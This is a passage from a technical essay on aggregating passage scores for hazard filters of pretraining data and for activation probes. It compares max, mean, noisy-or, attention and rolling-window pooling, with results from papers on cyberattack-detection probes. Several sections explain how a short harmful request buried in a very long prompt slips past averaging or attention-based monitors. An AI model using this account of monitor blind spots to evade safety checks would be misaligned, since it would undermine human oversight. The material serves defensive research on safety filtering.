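Scoring every passage of a long book takes a lot of compute and is unnecessary for some purposes. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (Cabrera-Diego, 2025) describes a classifier, built for a legal technology company, that sorts documents into 18 types, such as contracts, treaties and witness statements. The classifier splits each document into paragraphs, divides those longer than 128 tokens into chunks with a 16-token overlap, and reads a random selection of chunks in document order. The corpus had about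 12,400 documents in 25 languages. Because each run draws different chunks, the test was repeated 30 times. The median F-score, weighted by class size, was 0.898 with 62 chunks and 0.871 with 20. Scores for the 62-chunk model ranged only from 0.891 to 0.904.

These samples often covered most of the document, since half the documents had 62 paragraphs or fewer. But expert opinions had a median of 317 paragraphs, and the 62-chunk model still reached 0.859 on them. *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) also matched its full-text accuracy of 94.7% using 40 to 50% of each document's sentences.

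Sampling works here because almost any part of a treaty shows that it is a treaty. It can easily miss a single dangerous passage, because the rest of the book contains no trace of it. The 60,000-token textbook has about 469 chunks of 128 tokens, so a random sample of 48 has a 10% chance of including any particular one. If only one chunk were dangerous, a filter with 90% recall would find that chunk about 9% of the time. If 5% of the chunks were dangerous, the sample would include at least one about 92% of the time. A developer could therefore use samples to identify books about virology, then score every passage in those books.

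## Learning the rule from document labels

All the rules so far start from a classifier that can already score passages. To train one directly, scarce experts would have to mark the dangerous passages in many documents, which is slow. Labelling whole documents takes much less work. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled documents, then combined its chunk scores with a hand-chosen max rule. *Multiple-instance learning* instead builds the aggregation into the training. The classifier scores every passage, a *pooling function* combines the scores into one output for the document, and training adjusts the classifier until that output matches the document's label. Some pooling functions have settings that training can also adjust. Using multiple-instance learning, He and colleagues trained their chatbot probe on labels for whole exchanges, with a top-eight average as the pooling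 function.

In multi-instance learning, a document is a *bag* and its passages are *instances*, and only the bag has a label. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, take this definition from a 1997 paper on drug activity by Thomas Dietterich, Richard Lathrop and Tomás Lozano-Pérez. A molecule can take several shapes, and it has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target. The label shows whether a molecule works, but not which shape is responsible. Oded Maron and Lozano-Pérez soon developed a way to search for the features that make a bag positive. Foulds and Frank also describe later work that split text documents into passages, as a hazard filter does.

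They explain the idea with keychains. If a keychain opens a door, at least one of its keys fits, but we don't know which, and if it doesn't open the door, none of its keys fit. Similarly, if a textbook is correctly labelled harmless, all 120 of its passages are harmless, but if it is correctly labelled dangerous, we know only that at least one passage is dangerous.

### What a dangerous document is assumed to contain

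The keychain example relies on the *standard assumption* that a bag is positive if and only if at least one instance is. *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems* (2003) introduced alternatives, including a *threshold-based* assumption that requires a minimum number of positive instances. Under the *collective* assumption, every instance contributes equally to the label. Each assumption corresponds to a rule already described.

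| Assumption | What makes a document dangerous | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | At least one dangerous passage | Max rule |
| Threshold-based | At least *k* dangerous passages | Count rule |
| Collective | All its passages, contributing equally | Mean rule |

The 2003 paper also defines a *presence-based* assumption, under which a bag must contain at least one instance of each of several kinds to be positive. Foulds and Frank illustrate it with photographs of beaches, which must contain both sand and water. Similarly, a document might be dangerous only if it contains both a list of materials and a procedure for using them. A rule based on a single hazard score can't express this, because the classifier would need a separate score for each kind of passage.

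Foulds and Frank complain that researchers often leave their assumption unstated. For a hazard filter, the right assumption depends on how the documents were labelled. If a larger model labelled whole books, it may have missed a dangerous page among many harmless ones and labelled the book harmless. Training under the standard assumption would then lower that page's score along with the rest.

### How the best rule depends on the spread of hazard

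The best rule can be derived from how many passages in a dangerous document are dangerous. Let *p*₁(*x*) be the probability of observing *x* in a dangerous passage and *p*₀(*x*) the probability in a harmless one, where *x* can be the passage's text, its score or whether it was flagged. The passage's *likelihood ratio* is ℓ = *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). In the running example, the classifier flags 90% of dangerous passages and 0.5% of harmless ones. A flagged passage therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.005 = 180, and an unflagged one has a ratio of 0.1/0.995, or about 0.1.

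A document also has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all its observations if it is dangerous divided by their probability if it is harmless. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, dropping the documents with the highest ratios catches as many dangerous documents as possible for any given document false-positive rate.

Assume that passages are independent given their labels. The probability of a harmless document's observations is then the product *p*₀(*x*₁) × … × *p*₀(*x*ₙ). Suppose first that a dangerous document contains exactly one dangerous passage, which is equally likely to be anywhere. If it is passage *i*, then *p*₁(*x*ᵢ) replaces *p*₀(*x*ᵢ) in the product. Averaging over the *n* possible positions and dividing by the harmless product cancels all the other terms, which leaves

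Λ = (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ) / *n*.

A document's likelihood ratio is the average of its passages' ratios, but it behaves like a soft maximum because those ratios vary so widely that the largest usually makes up most of the average. One flag gives the textbook a ratio of 1.6 and the two-passage forum post a ratio of 90. The flag is weaker evidence in the textbook because any of its 120 passages could have produced a false alarm.

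Now suppose that every passage in a dangerous document is dangerous. The ratio becomes the product

Λ = ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓₙ,

and taking logarithms turns it into a sum, ln ℓ₁ + … + ln ℓₙ. If dangerous and harmless passages were equally common in the training data, an accurate classifier's logit is the same as ln ℓ, so the best rule adds up the logits. This is close to the logit average described earlier. A single flag in the textbook now counts for almost nothing. At least 37 of the 120 passages need flags before the evidence favours "dangerous".

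If exactly two passages are dangerous, the ratio is the average of ℓᵢℓⱼ over all pairs of passages. For the textbook, one flag gives 0.31, which is evidence that the book is harmless, while two flags give 5.1, evidence that it is dangerous. This explains why the two-flag rule did much better on the textbook with three dangerous passages than on the textbook with one.

Independence matters much more for the product than for the average. If one misleading page produces flags on four neighbouring passages, the average rises from 1.6 to 6.1. Each additional flag multiplies the product by about 1,800, as if it were independent evidence. With the product, a virology textbook whose vocabulary repeatedly triggers false flags would soon look certain to be dangerous.

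Research on sound recognition shows the same pattern. *Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly labeled Data* (2022) trained detectors on recordings labelled with the sounds they contain but not when those sounds occur. Taking the maximum score across short slices of audio worked well for brief sounds such as cutlery, and averaging the scores worked well for long ones such as a large vehicle.

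### Four other pooling functions

Most pooling functions in multiple-instance learning lie somewhere between these extremes. *Noisy-or* treats each score as the probability that a passage is dangerous and calculates the probability that at least one is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…(1 − *s*ₙ).

Noisy-or follows from the standard assumption if the scores are accurate and the passages are independent. But many small scores add up. A document with 120 harmless passages, each scored 0.02, gets 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 0.91. Its score passes 0.5 at 35 such passages, even though no single passage looks suspicious. The 0.91 would be correct if each passage really had an independent 2% chance of being dangerous, but classifiers are rarely that accurate near zero, where the difference between 0.02 and 0.0002 decides whether a filter keeps a book.

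*Log-sum-exp* is a smoothed maximum with an adjustable sharpness β:

*P* = (1/β) ln[(e^(β*s*₁) + … + e^(β*s*ₙ)) / *n*].

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Provable Multi-instance Deep AUC Maximization with Stochastic Pooling* that log-sum-exp moves from the mean to the maximum as its sharpness, β, increases. When one score stands out in a document of *n* passages, the result is roughly that score minus ln(*n*)/β, so the function penalizes longer documents. With β = 10, the penalty is 0.07 for a forum post, 0.48 for the textbook and 0.64 for a book of 600 passages. Applied to the logarithms of the likelihood ratios with β = 1, log-sum-exp gives exactly the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio, which is the best statistic for detecting a single dangerous passage.

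Kraus, Ba and Frey (2015), in *Classifying and Segmenting Microscopy Images Using Convolutional Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed *noisy-and* for images in which hundreds of cells share a label and a few do not. It gives a high output once the mean score *m* passes a soft threshold *c*:

*P* = [σ(*g*(*m* − *c*)) − σ(−*gc*)] / [σ(*g*(1 − *c*)) − σ(−*gc*)].

Here σ is the function that converts a logit to a score, and *g* sets how sharply the output rises. The parameter *c* is learned during training, and the remaining terms make the output run from 0 to 1. Since *P* depends only on the mean and always rises with it, noisy-and makes the same decisions as a mean rule with a suitable threshold. Its advantage is learning from the data what share of positive instances is enough.

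The table applies these functions to the running example, with scores of 0.95 for the dangerous passage and 0.02 for all others. Noisy-and has *g* = 10 and *c* = 0.1.

| Pooling function | Harmless textbook | Textbook with one dangerous passage | Forum post with one dangerous passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Noisy-or | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
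| Noisy-and | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.97 |

Under noisy-or, no single threshold works well for both lengths, because the harmless textbook scores almost as high as the dangerous forum post.

Kraus and colleagues found that noisy-or and an older function both failed on their microscope images because they were too sensitive to outliers. The older function adds up the odds *s*/(1 − *s*) of all the instances and is closely related to the average of likelihood ratios above. On images of yeast cells, noisy-and reached a mean average precision of 0.950, compared with 0.915 for plain averaging. These results fit the derivation, since a function designed to find one positive instance is poorly suited to images in which most instances are positive.

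*Attention pooling* learns how much weight each passage deserves. In the version by Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, a neural network represents each passage as a list of numbers *v*ᵢ, called an embedding. A second, small network gives the passage a relevance value *u*ᵢ, and the pooled embedding is

*z* = *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *w*ᵢ = e^(*u*ᵢ) / (e^(*u*₁) + … + e^(*u*ₙ)).

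A final classifier turns *z* into a score for the document. The weights always add up to 1, so dilution is still possible. In the textbook, the dangerous passage gets half the total weight only if its e^*u* is 119 times as large as that of each other passage. In this version, *u* stays within fixed limits after training, so a long enough document will always dilute a single passage. The next section describes how attention pooling performed on very long prompts.

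Ilse and colleagues tested attention on two small sets of tissue images, with each image cut into patches. They report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On 100 images of colon tissue, attention reached 0.97, compared with 0.94 for averaging the patch embeddings and 0.92 for taking their maximum in each dimension. On 58 images of breast tissue, the better of two versions of attention tied with averaging at 0.80, and the maximum reached 0.65. In another test, a bag of handwritten digits was positive if it contained a 9. Attention's advantage was clearest with few training bags, and the methods gave very similar results with enough training data.

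### What each function sends back in training

A pooling function also determines which passages the classifier learns from. After each document, training computes how a small change in each passage score would change the error, then adjusts the classifier to raise the document's score if the document is dangerous or lower it if the document is harmless.

With max pooling, only the highest-scoring passage receives the training signal from the document label. In a harmless textbook, that passage is the worst false alarm, so correcting its score is useful. In a dangerous textbook early in training, the highest-scoring passage may well be harmless, in which case training raises the wrong score. If a book has several dangerous passages, the classifier learns from only one of them at a time.

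Mean pooling gives every passage in a document the same training signal. That is right for harmless documents, but in the altered textbook it raises the scores of 119 harmless passages along with the dangerous one. Noisy-and also gives every passage the same signal, which is strongest when the mean score is near the learned threshold. Log-sum-exp divides the signal in proportion to e^(β*s). With β = 10, the dangerous passage receives 99% of the signal once its score reaches 0.95, but at the start of training, when all the scores are similar, every passage receives about the same amount.

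With noisy-or, a dangerous document provides almost no training signal once its score is high. If every passage in a dangerous textbook still scores 0.02, noisy-or gives the book 0.91, which is already close to the correct label. The gradient raising each passage's logit is then about 500 times smaller than the one max pooling gives its top passage. The classifier can therefore label the book correctly without learning to identify the dangerous passage.

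Wang, Li and Metze (2018) observed this failure in speech recognition in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*. They trained a network on 206 hours of talks, telling it only which of 39 speech sounds occurred in each utterance, then tested whether it could write out the sounds in order. Its error rate was 40.7% with max pooling and 91.5% with noisy-or, where most of the output was blank. A system trained on correctly ordered sounds had an error rate of 14.9%. In one utterance of 130 frames (short slices of audio), a sound had a probability of about 0.02 in every frame, and noisy-or combined these into a probability of 0.93 that the sound occurred in the utterance.

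Noisy-or also penalized false alarms too heavily, because it treats neighbouring frames as independent. When the max-pooling network wrongly detected a sound, its scores exceeded 0.999 for seven frames in a row. Max pooling counts that as one mistake, with a training error of about 15.5, while noisy-or would count it seven times, for an error of at least 48.

In a second experiment on traffic and warning sounds, max and noisy-or were almost equally good at deciding whether a recording contained a sound, with F1 scores of 50.1 and 49.6. The frame scores from noisy-or were much less useful than those from max for finding when the sound occurred, even after Wang and colleagues chose the best possible thresholds. A hazard filter trained with noisy-or could also do well on document labels while scoring passages too poorly to locate the dangerous one.

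The same researchers, Wang, Li and Metze, compared five functions on these sounds in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018). They trained on about 50,000 ten-second recordings and tested both the decision for the whole recording and the location of each sound to within a second. Two of the functions are weighted averages. *Linear softmax* weights each score *s* by itself, and *exponential softmax* weights it by e^*s*. All results are percentages.

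| Pooling function | F1, whole recordings | Precision, one-second segments | Recall, one-second segments | F1, one-second segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Mean | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 |

Max pooling missed most of the segments that contained a sound, as expected if training rewards finding only one such segment. Mean pooling found many more but raised many false alarms. Exponential softmax behaved much like the mean because, with scores between 0 and 1, no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another. Linear softmax did best on segments. In a positive recording, it raises the scores that are more than half the pooled output and lowers the rest, which separates the two groups. The differences were smaller when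 Wang and colleagues trained on two million recordings.

When a recording lacks the target sound, training can lower an attention model's output either by lowering the high frame scores or by moving weight away from them. Wang and colleagues found that training often moved the weight, so frames with false alarms kept their high scores but had little effect on the output. This matters for safety because a developer who trained an attention model on documents and then applied a max rule to its passage scores could get many false alarms that had never appeared in the document results.

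Another reason to prefer max pooling is that it needs less memory during training. Zhu and colleagues point out that almost every other function requires the whole bag in memory, which was a problem for them because their medical scans contained up to hundreds of images. With max pooling, a developer can score the passages one by one and then train on the top passage alone. Training on a random sample of passages is risky because the sample can omit the dangerous passage but keep the document's label. A sample of eight passages from the altered textbook would miss the dangerous one 93% of the time and still be labeled "dangerous". Zhu and colleagues instead kept a running estimate of the pooled result for each bag and updated it from small samples.

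### Finding false statements in long answers

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) is the most recent comparison of max and mean pooling on long text. It trains detectors for *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact, on the numbers that the model computes internally for each token of its answer. GPT-5 mini, a commercial model, labelled whole answers as factual or hallucinated, so the training labels did not mark which words were wrong.

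The detector turns each token into 256 features. For each feature, it takes either the maximum or the mean over the tokens, then calculates a score from the 256 results. The table gives the AUC on requests for long factual answers at two length limits.

| Model that wrote the answers | Limit in tokens | Mean pooling | Max pooling | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 256 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 1.3 |
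| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1,024 | 0.851 | 0.861 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion parameters | 256 | 0.669 | 0.750 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion parameters | 1,024 | 0.728 | 0.849 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 256 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 1,024 | 0.742 | 0.788 | 4.6 |

Max pooling performed best in every row. On two of the three models, its lead grew with the length of the answers, as expected if averaging dilutes a few false statements among many true ones. On short answers of 6 to 35 tokens, its average lead was only 1.5 to 2.1 points.

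Fujikawa and Sato also showed mathematically that mean pooling weakens the training signal. If only *q* of *T* tokens carry relevant information and the rest contribute nothing, the signal shrinks by a factor roughly proportional to *T*/*q*. For one dangerous passage among 120, the factor would be around 120. This is an extreme case, because real harmless passages contribute something.

Length alone may not explain the growing lead on Mistral-Nemo. The longer answers came from different prompts and had a different mix of labels, and only 69 of the Mistral-Nemo answers used for training at the longer limit contained hallucinations. The lead does not grow on the smaller Llama model, whose answers lengthened less.

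This detector also differs from the max rule because it takes the maximum of each feature separately, so its final score can combine evidence from 256 different tokens, while the max rule uses the score of a single passage. Fujikawa and Sato also tried taking the maximum of the model's raw internal numbers, before a trained layer had turned them into features, and this did worse than the mean in nine of twelve tests on short answers. An existing method that averages the scores of the top 10% of tokens reached 0.783 on the largest model's long answers, almost the same as max pooling. The experiment is good evidence against averaging over all tokens, but weaker evidence for preferring a maximum to a top-*k* average.

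### Copying the document's label to every token

Multiple-instance learning treats the labels of single passages as unknown. A cruder method skips the pooling function and copies each document's label to everything in it. Rathi and Radford tried this on educational web pages and scientific papers, again using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted a classifier to identify individual medical tokens, but in many fields nobody has token-level labels.

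Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents, or single sentences, as medical or not, and gave each token the label of the text that contained it. They trained simple classifiers on these labels, using the internal features of a small language model, and tested them on token labels from a separate, more detailed method. These classifiers were only slightly worse than one trained on the detailed labels. They also used the classifiers to filter training data for models with up to 521 million parameters. The filters still worked, though a little less well, and the disadvantage grew with model size.

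Copied labels can work because the errors partly cancel out. An ordinary word such as "however" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so its copied labels are mixed and the classifier learns little from it. A word such as "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones. In general, suppose half of the training passages come from dangerous documents, and a share *f* of the passages in those documents is really dangerous. For a passage with likelihood ratio ℓ, the odds that its copied label is "dangerous" are

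*f*ℓ + (1 − *f*).

These odds rise with ℓ for every value of *f*, so a classifier trained on unlimited data would still rank passages correctly. But the contrast between passages depends heavily on *f*. The following table gives the scores an ideal classifier would learn for two passages, with likelihood ratios of 180 and 0.1.

| Share of passages that are dangerous in dangerous documents | Score at a ratio of 180 | Score at a ratio of 0.1 |
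|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| One in 120 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The medical experiment was probably closer to the first row, since about half the tokens in documents classified as medical were medical. The altered textbook belongs in the second row, where the contrast is so small that accidental differences between books could easily hide it when there are few dangerous documents. The result therefore supports learning passage scores from document labels when the hazard fills much of each dangerous document, but it is not evidence that the method can find one dangerous paragraph in a book.

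The calculation also assumes that the harmless passages in dangerous documents resemble those in harmless documents, which is unlikely for weapons knowledge. The other 119 passages of the altered textbook are about virology, while most harmless documents on the web are about something else. A classifier could fit the labels well by learning to recognise virology, but it would then flag every virology textbook. Multiple-instance learning has the same weakness, since a harmless page of virology can predict the document's label almost as well as the dangerous page can. The training data therefore needs many virology books that someone has checked and labelled harmless, so that the subject alone no longer predicts the label. A developer would also need a test set of individually labelled passages from such books, because good results on document labels cannot show whether the classifier has learned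 the hazard or the subject.

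## How the rules performed on very long inputs

Dilution and false alarms both get worse with length, so very long texts are the hardest test of an aggregation rule. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports such a test on chatbot prompts. The classifiers detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than dangerous pretraining documents, but the long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, 15 times the length of the invented textbook.

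The classifiers are probes, like those of He and colleagues. They score every token from the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on about 3,200 short prompts and conversations. To make long test prompts, they took users' coding questions and added whole software repositories on related subjects until the prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In the harmful versions, they put a short request for help with an attack at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

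Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold on short prompts only, by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates. A false positive on an ordinary prompt had a weight of 50 and a miss had a weight of 5, because attacks are rare and the researchers wanted to flag almost no ordinary users. False positives on harmless cybersecurity questions had a weight of only 2. The prompts for setting thresholds were all either ordinary or attacks, so the quantity to minimize was

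(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

Lowering a threshold was therefore worthwhile only if it cut the miss rate by more than ten percentage points for each point it added to the false positive rate. The table shows the results in percent.

| Rule | False positives, short prompts | Misses, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | Misses, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05 | 13.69 | 0.5 | 99.13 |
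| Attention pooling | 0.3 | 9.98 | 0.0 | 87.88 |
| Maximum, after training with attention | 1.88 | 8.35 | 43.97 | 0.0 |
| Maximum, after training with the maximum | 0.3 | 15.31 | 7.76 | 0.4 |
| Maximum of rolling averages | 0.7 | 8.58 | 1.23 | 3.03 |
| Attention pooling, after training on long prompts too | 0.6 | 9.40 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

All six probes look usable on short prompts. On long prompts, the mean missed nearly every attack, while one of the maximum rules caught every attack but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. The long prompts included 812 harmless ones, and the miss rates in the first five rows are consistent with 231 harmful ones, so each miss would add about 0.4 percentage points to the miss rate. The last row does not fit these totals, which suggests its test prompts were slightly different.

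### Why averaging and attention missed the attacks

A 100-token harmful request makes up 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Even if each of its tokens scored 20 points higher than the surrounding code, the request would raise the mean by only about 0.002, compared with 2 in a 1,000-token prompt. This insensitivity to short passages also explains why the mean produced few false positives.

Attention pooling can avoid dilution by giving the request more weight. For the request to receive half of the total weight, each of its tokens needs about nine times the weight of an average token elsewhere in a 1,000-token prompt, and about 9,000 times in a 900,000-token prompt. Training only on short prompts puts little pressure on a probe to learn such large differences.

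On long prompts, attention pooling produced no false positives and had a miss rate of 87.88%. These results contradict the paper's statement that attention pooling "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", which would mean too many false positives. They do fit its statement that taking a maximum prevents dilution.

Classifiers that read the whole text also appear to err more by missing harmful text than by flagging safe text. In the *LongGuard* tests, Chen, Wu and Hu saw recall on unsafe samples collapse as inputs grew, while average recall on safe samples fell by only 1.3 points. For unsafe prompts, recall was 74% when the harmful sample made up at least half of the text and 32% when it made up less than 0.5%. Kramár and colleagues also asked full language models to judge their million-token prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the attacks and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%, both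 with false-positive rates below 1%.

Attention pooling did well after training on long prompts, so it can handle long inputs if it learns suitable weights. However, this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The model's activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not all fit in chip memory, so the researchers had to build a system to load them in parts.

### Why the maximum raised false alarms

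Each probe in these experiments has ten sets of token scores, called heads. The maximum used here adds up each head's highest score anywhere in the prompt, which makes it slightly more complicated than the max rule. As with the max rule, harmless code cannot dilute an attack, but each of the 900,000 tokens is another chance for a false alarm. If one token were enough to flag a prompt and errors were independent, a rate of one false alarm per 1.6 million tokens would flag 44% of harmless prompts. The ten scores in the sum can also come from ten unrelated pieces of code that would not have raised an alarm separately.

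The worst result came from training with attention pooling and then replacing attention with the maximum in use. With attention pooling, a harmless token can keep a high score as long as its weight is low, as Wang and colleagues saw in their sound detectors. The maximum ignores those weights, so the high scores count in full. Training with the maximum corrects the highest scores in harmless prompts, and reduced false positives from 43.97% to 7.76%. However, short training prompts can't include every unusual token that appears in a million tokens of code.

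Kramár and colleagues trained a simpler, linear probe with the mean, then changed only the final rule, replacing the mean with the highest value of a running average in which the newest token has half the weight. Misses on long prompts fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, but false positives rose from 0.5% to 13.55%.

### The maximum of rolling averages

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced a compromise for probes. It averages the scores in every run, or window, of *w* consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

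max over *i* of (*s*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *s*ᵢ₊*w*₋₁) / *w*.

Each token's score is averaged only with its neighbours' scores, so dilution no longer depends on the length of the prompt. A 100-token request fills many ten-token windows, whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or a million. A stray high score also has less effect than under a plain maximum. If one token scores 20 and its nine neighbours each score −4, the window averages −1.6, which is lower than the average for a window of ten tokens that each score 3.

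Kramár and colleagues used ten-token windows and weighted the tokens in each window by attention. This weakens the protection against stray tokens, since a single token with a large weight can still dominate its window. Even so, the probe, which was not trained on long prompts, flagged only ten of the 812 harmless long prompts and missed seven of the 231 attacks.

They also tried replacing the rolling averages with the plain maximum after training. This wrongly flagged 15 prompts and missed four, which is about as good as keeping the rolling averages. The plain maximum had a false-positive rate of 43.97% after training with attention, 7.76% after training with the maximum and 1.85% after training with rolling averages. This suggests that rolling averages help mainly by improving the token scores the probe learns during training, and matter less in the final decision.

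These comparisons are noisy. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the short validation prompts. Results for the plain maximum varied widely between starting points. In the probe trained with the maximum, increasing the number of heads from 10 to 20 raised the false positive rate on long prompts from 7.76% to 82.14%. The researchers used rolling averages for the final decision as well, because that version was more consistent.

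An automated search supports the use of maxima. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, started from attention pooling and tried about 2,500 designs. Both designs that the researchers selected for further testing use maxima. The better one had 1.72% false positives and 4.76% misses on long prompts. This result is weaker evidence of how the design would perform at untested lengths, because the search used feedback from some long prompts.

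### How much the threshold matters

Kramár and colleagues repeated the test with a weight of 1 for misses instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds. The table gives the results on long prompts, in percent.

| Rule | False positives, weight 5 | Misses, weight 5 | False positives, weight 1 | Misses, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 99.13 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Attention pooling | 0.0 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 92.21 |
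| Maximum, after training with attention | 43.97 | 0.0 | 3.82 | 2.16 |
| Maximum, after training with the maximum | 7.76 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 3.90 |
| Maximum of rolling averages | 1.23 | 3.03 | 0.37 | 9.96 |

The maximum rule that had performed worst now wrongly flagged 31 harmless prompts instead of 357, and missed only five attacks. Some of the improvement may come from a different starting point, since the new weights also affected which one was chosen. But most of the original problem was probably that the threshold suited short prompts and was too low for long ones.

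A similar adjustment is unlikely to make the mean work well. Its threshold would have to be much lower, and in a prompt this long the request probably changes the average less than ordinary differences between codebases do. A lower threshold might help attention pooling more, but the researchers do not report how well its scores separate harmful from harmless long prompts.

Combining all the errors into one figure can hide these failures. Kramár and colleagues also calculated an overall weighted error from nine sets of test prompts, where lower is better. The mean scored 6.18% and the maximum after training with attention scored 21.93%, so the mean ranks well ahead even though it missed 99% of the long attacks and the maximum missed none. The published totals match a weight of 2 for misses, not the stated 5, but the order would be the same with either.

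### Why averaging did better on short conversations

McKenzie and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking on much shorter texts. They trained probes on about 8,000 invented messages to detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's mistake could do serious harm. They then tested the probes on six other collections with average lengths of 23 to 804 tokens. No conversation was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

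McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules: the mean, the maximum, the maximum of rolling averages over 40 tokens, the score of the last token, attention pooling, and softmax pooling, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Attention pooling, softmax pooling and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. The two maximum rules came close only on conversations between doctors and patients, where the researchers suggest that particular words may be enough to determine the answer.

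The researchers think this is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the attention probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. Taking the maximum score would have ignored those words. But even at this length, harmless text could still lower an average. This could happen when the researchers asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people.

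He and colleagues retested several rules on the same six collections with three other models. The mean, softmax or attention came first in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and the rolling probe of Kramár and colleagues never came first. On the chemical-weapons tests, where exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, the rolling probe beat the mean by 14 to 19 points on all three models. The ranking therefore changed at a length far below a million tokens, but the subject and labels also changed, so length may not explain the difference.

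Length alone cannot explain these results. Max pooling clearly beat mean pooling on the longer Mistral-Nemo answers that Fujikawa and Sato tested for false statements, even though those answers averaged 922 tokens, not much more than the longest collection used by McKenzie and colleagues. A single false statement makes an answer count as false, but a conversation is not high-stakes just because it contains one alarming word. The long prompts in the Google DeepMind test are like the false answers, because one harmful request makes the whole prompt harmful.

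The results also depend on how performance was measured. McKenzie and colleagues mainly used the AUC, which needs no threshold, so it doesn't penalize a rule whose scores all rise with length. Kramár and colleagues set a threshold on short prompts and applied it to prompts at least 90 times as long. When they used the AUC on public classification datasets, with the same kind of text in training and testing, attention pooling had the highest median and the rolling probe was less than half a point behind.

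Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, found that the best rule can depend on when the decision is made. They used probes to detect harmful answers from a chatbot. On complete answers, the mean had an AUC of 0.982 and a rolling rule had 0.971. When a probe could raise an alarm at any point while the chatbot was writing, both rules caught about 91% of the harmful answers, but the mean wrongly flagged 8.1% of the safe ones and the rolling rule 1.7%. Allowing an alarm at any point amounts to taking the maximum of the running scores, and the mean of the first few tokens is unreliable.

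### What applies to pretraining documents

No published experiment appears to have compared aggregation rules on a pretraining corpus. Rathi and Radford came closest by comparing filtering whole documents with filtering single tokens, but those methods differ in what they remove as well as in how they decide. Glarou and Jaggi selected medical documents with a classifier that works like fastText but averages over chunks instead of words. It reached an AUC of 0.98, but finding documents about medicine is a different task from finding a dangerous paragraph in a document about something else, and they report no other rule for comparison.

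Few web documents are long enough for the choice of aggregation rule to matter. *TBDFiltering* (2026), a paper on selecting good training text, reports that the 367 million documents in the web corpus C4 produced only 394 million chunks, so at least 92% of the documents had a single chunk. The average document has about 470 tokens, and the long prompts at Google DeepMind were nearly 2,000 times as long.

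Averaging should also fail on books, because many low scores dilute a few high ones in any kind of text. Setting a threshold on short texts should still be risky, as should training a classifier with one rule and making decisions with another.

The probes' error rates do not carry over to documents. A probe scores every token, so a maximum over a long prompt has 900,000 chances for error, while the 60,000-token textbook has 120 passage scores. Each passage score also combines the evidence from 500 tokens, so the max rule for documents is closer to a maximum of rolling averages than to a maximum over single tokens. The 44% false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to how the rule performs on documents. However, a probe's score for each token also reflects the preceding text, whereas a passage classifier usually scores each passage without using the rest of the book.

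The planted attacks were probably easier to find than dangerous passages in real documents. A request for help with an attack differs in form and purpose from the code around it, but a dangerous paragraph in a virology textbook may look much like the harmless paragraphs around it. The harmless long prompts were also easy to classify because they contained ordinary coding questions. Kramár and colleagues tested harmless questions about cybersecurity only in short prompts and conversations. On the short prompts, the maximum of rolling averages wrongly flagged 6.71% of these questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. A harmless virology textbook is more like a very long cybersecurity question than an ordinary coding prompt, so a filter would probably wrongly drop far more than 1.23% of such books, the rate at which harmless long code prompts were flagged.

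## Setting thresholds by cost and document length

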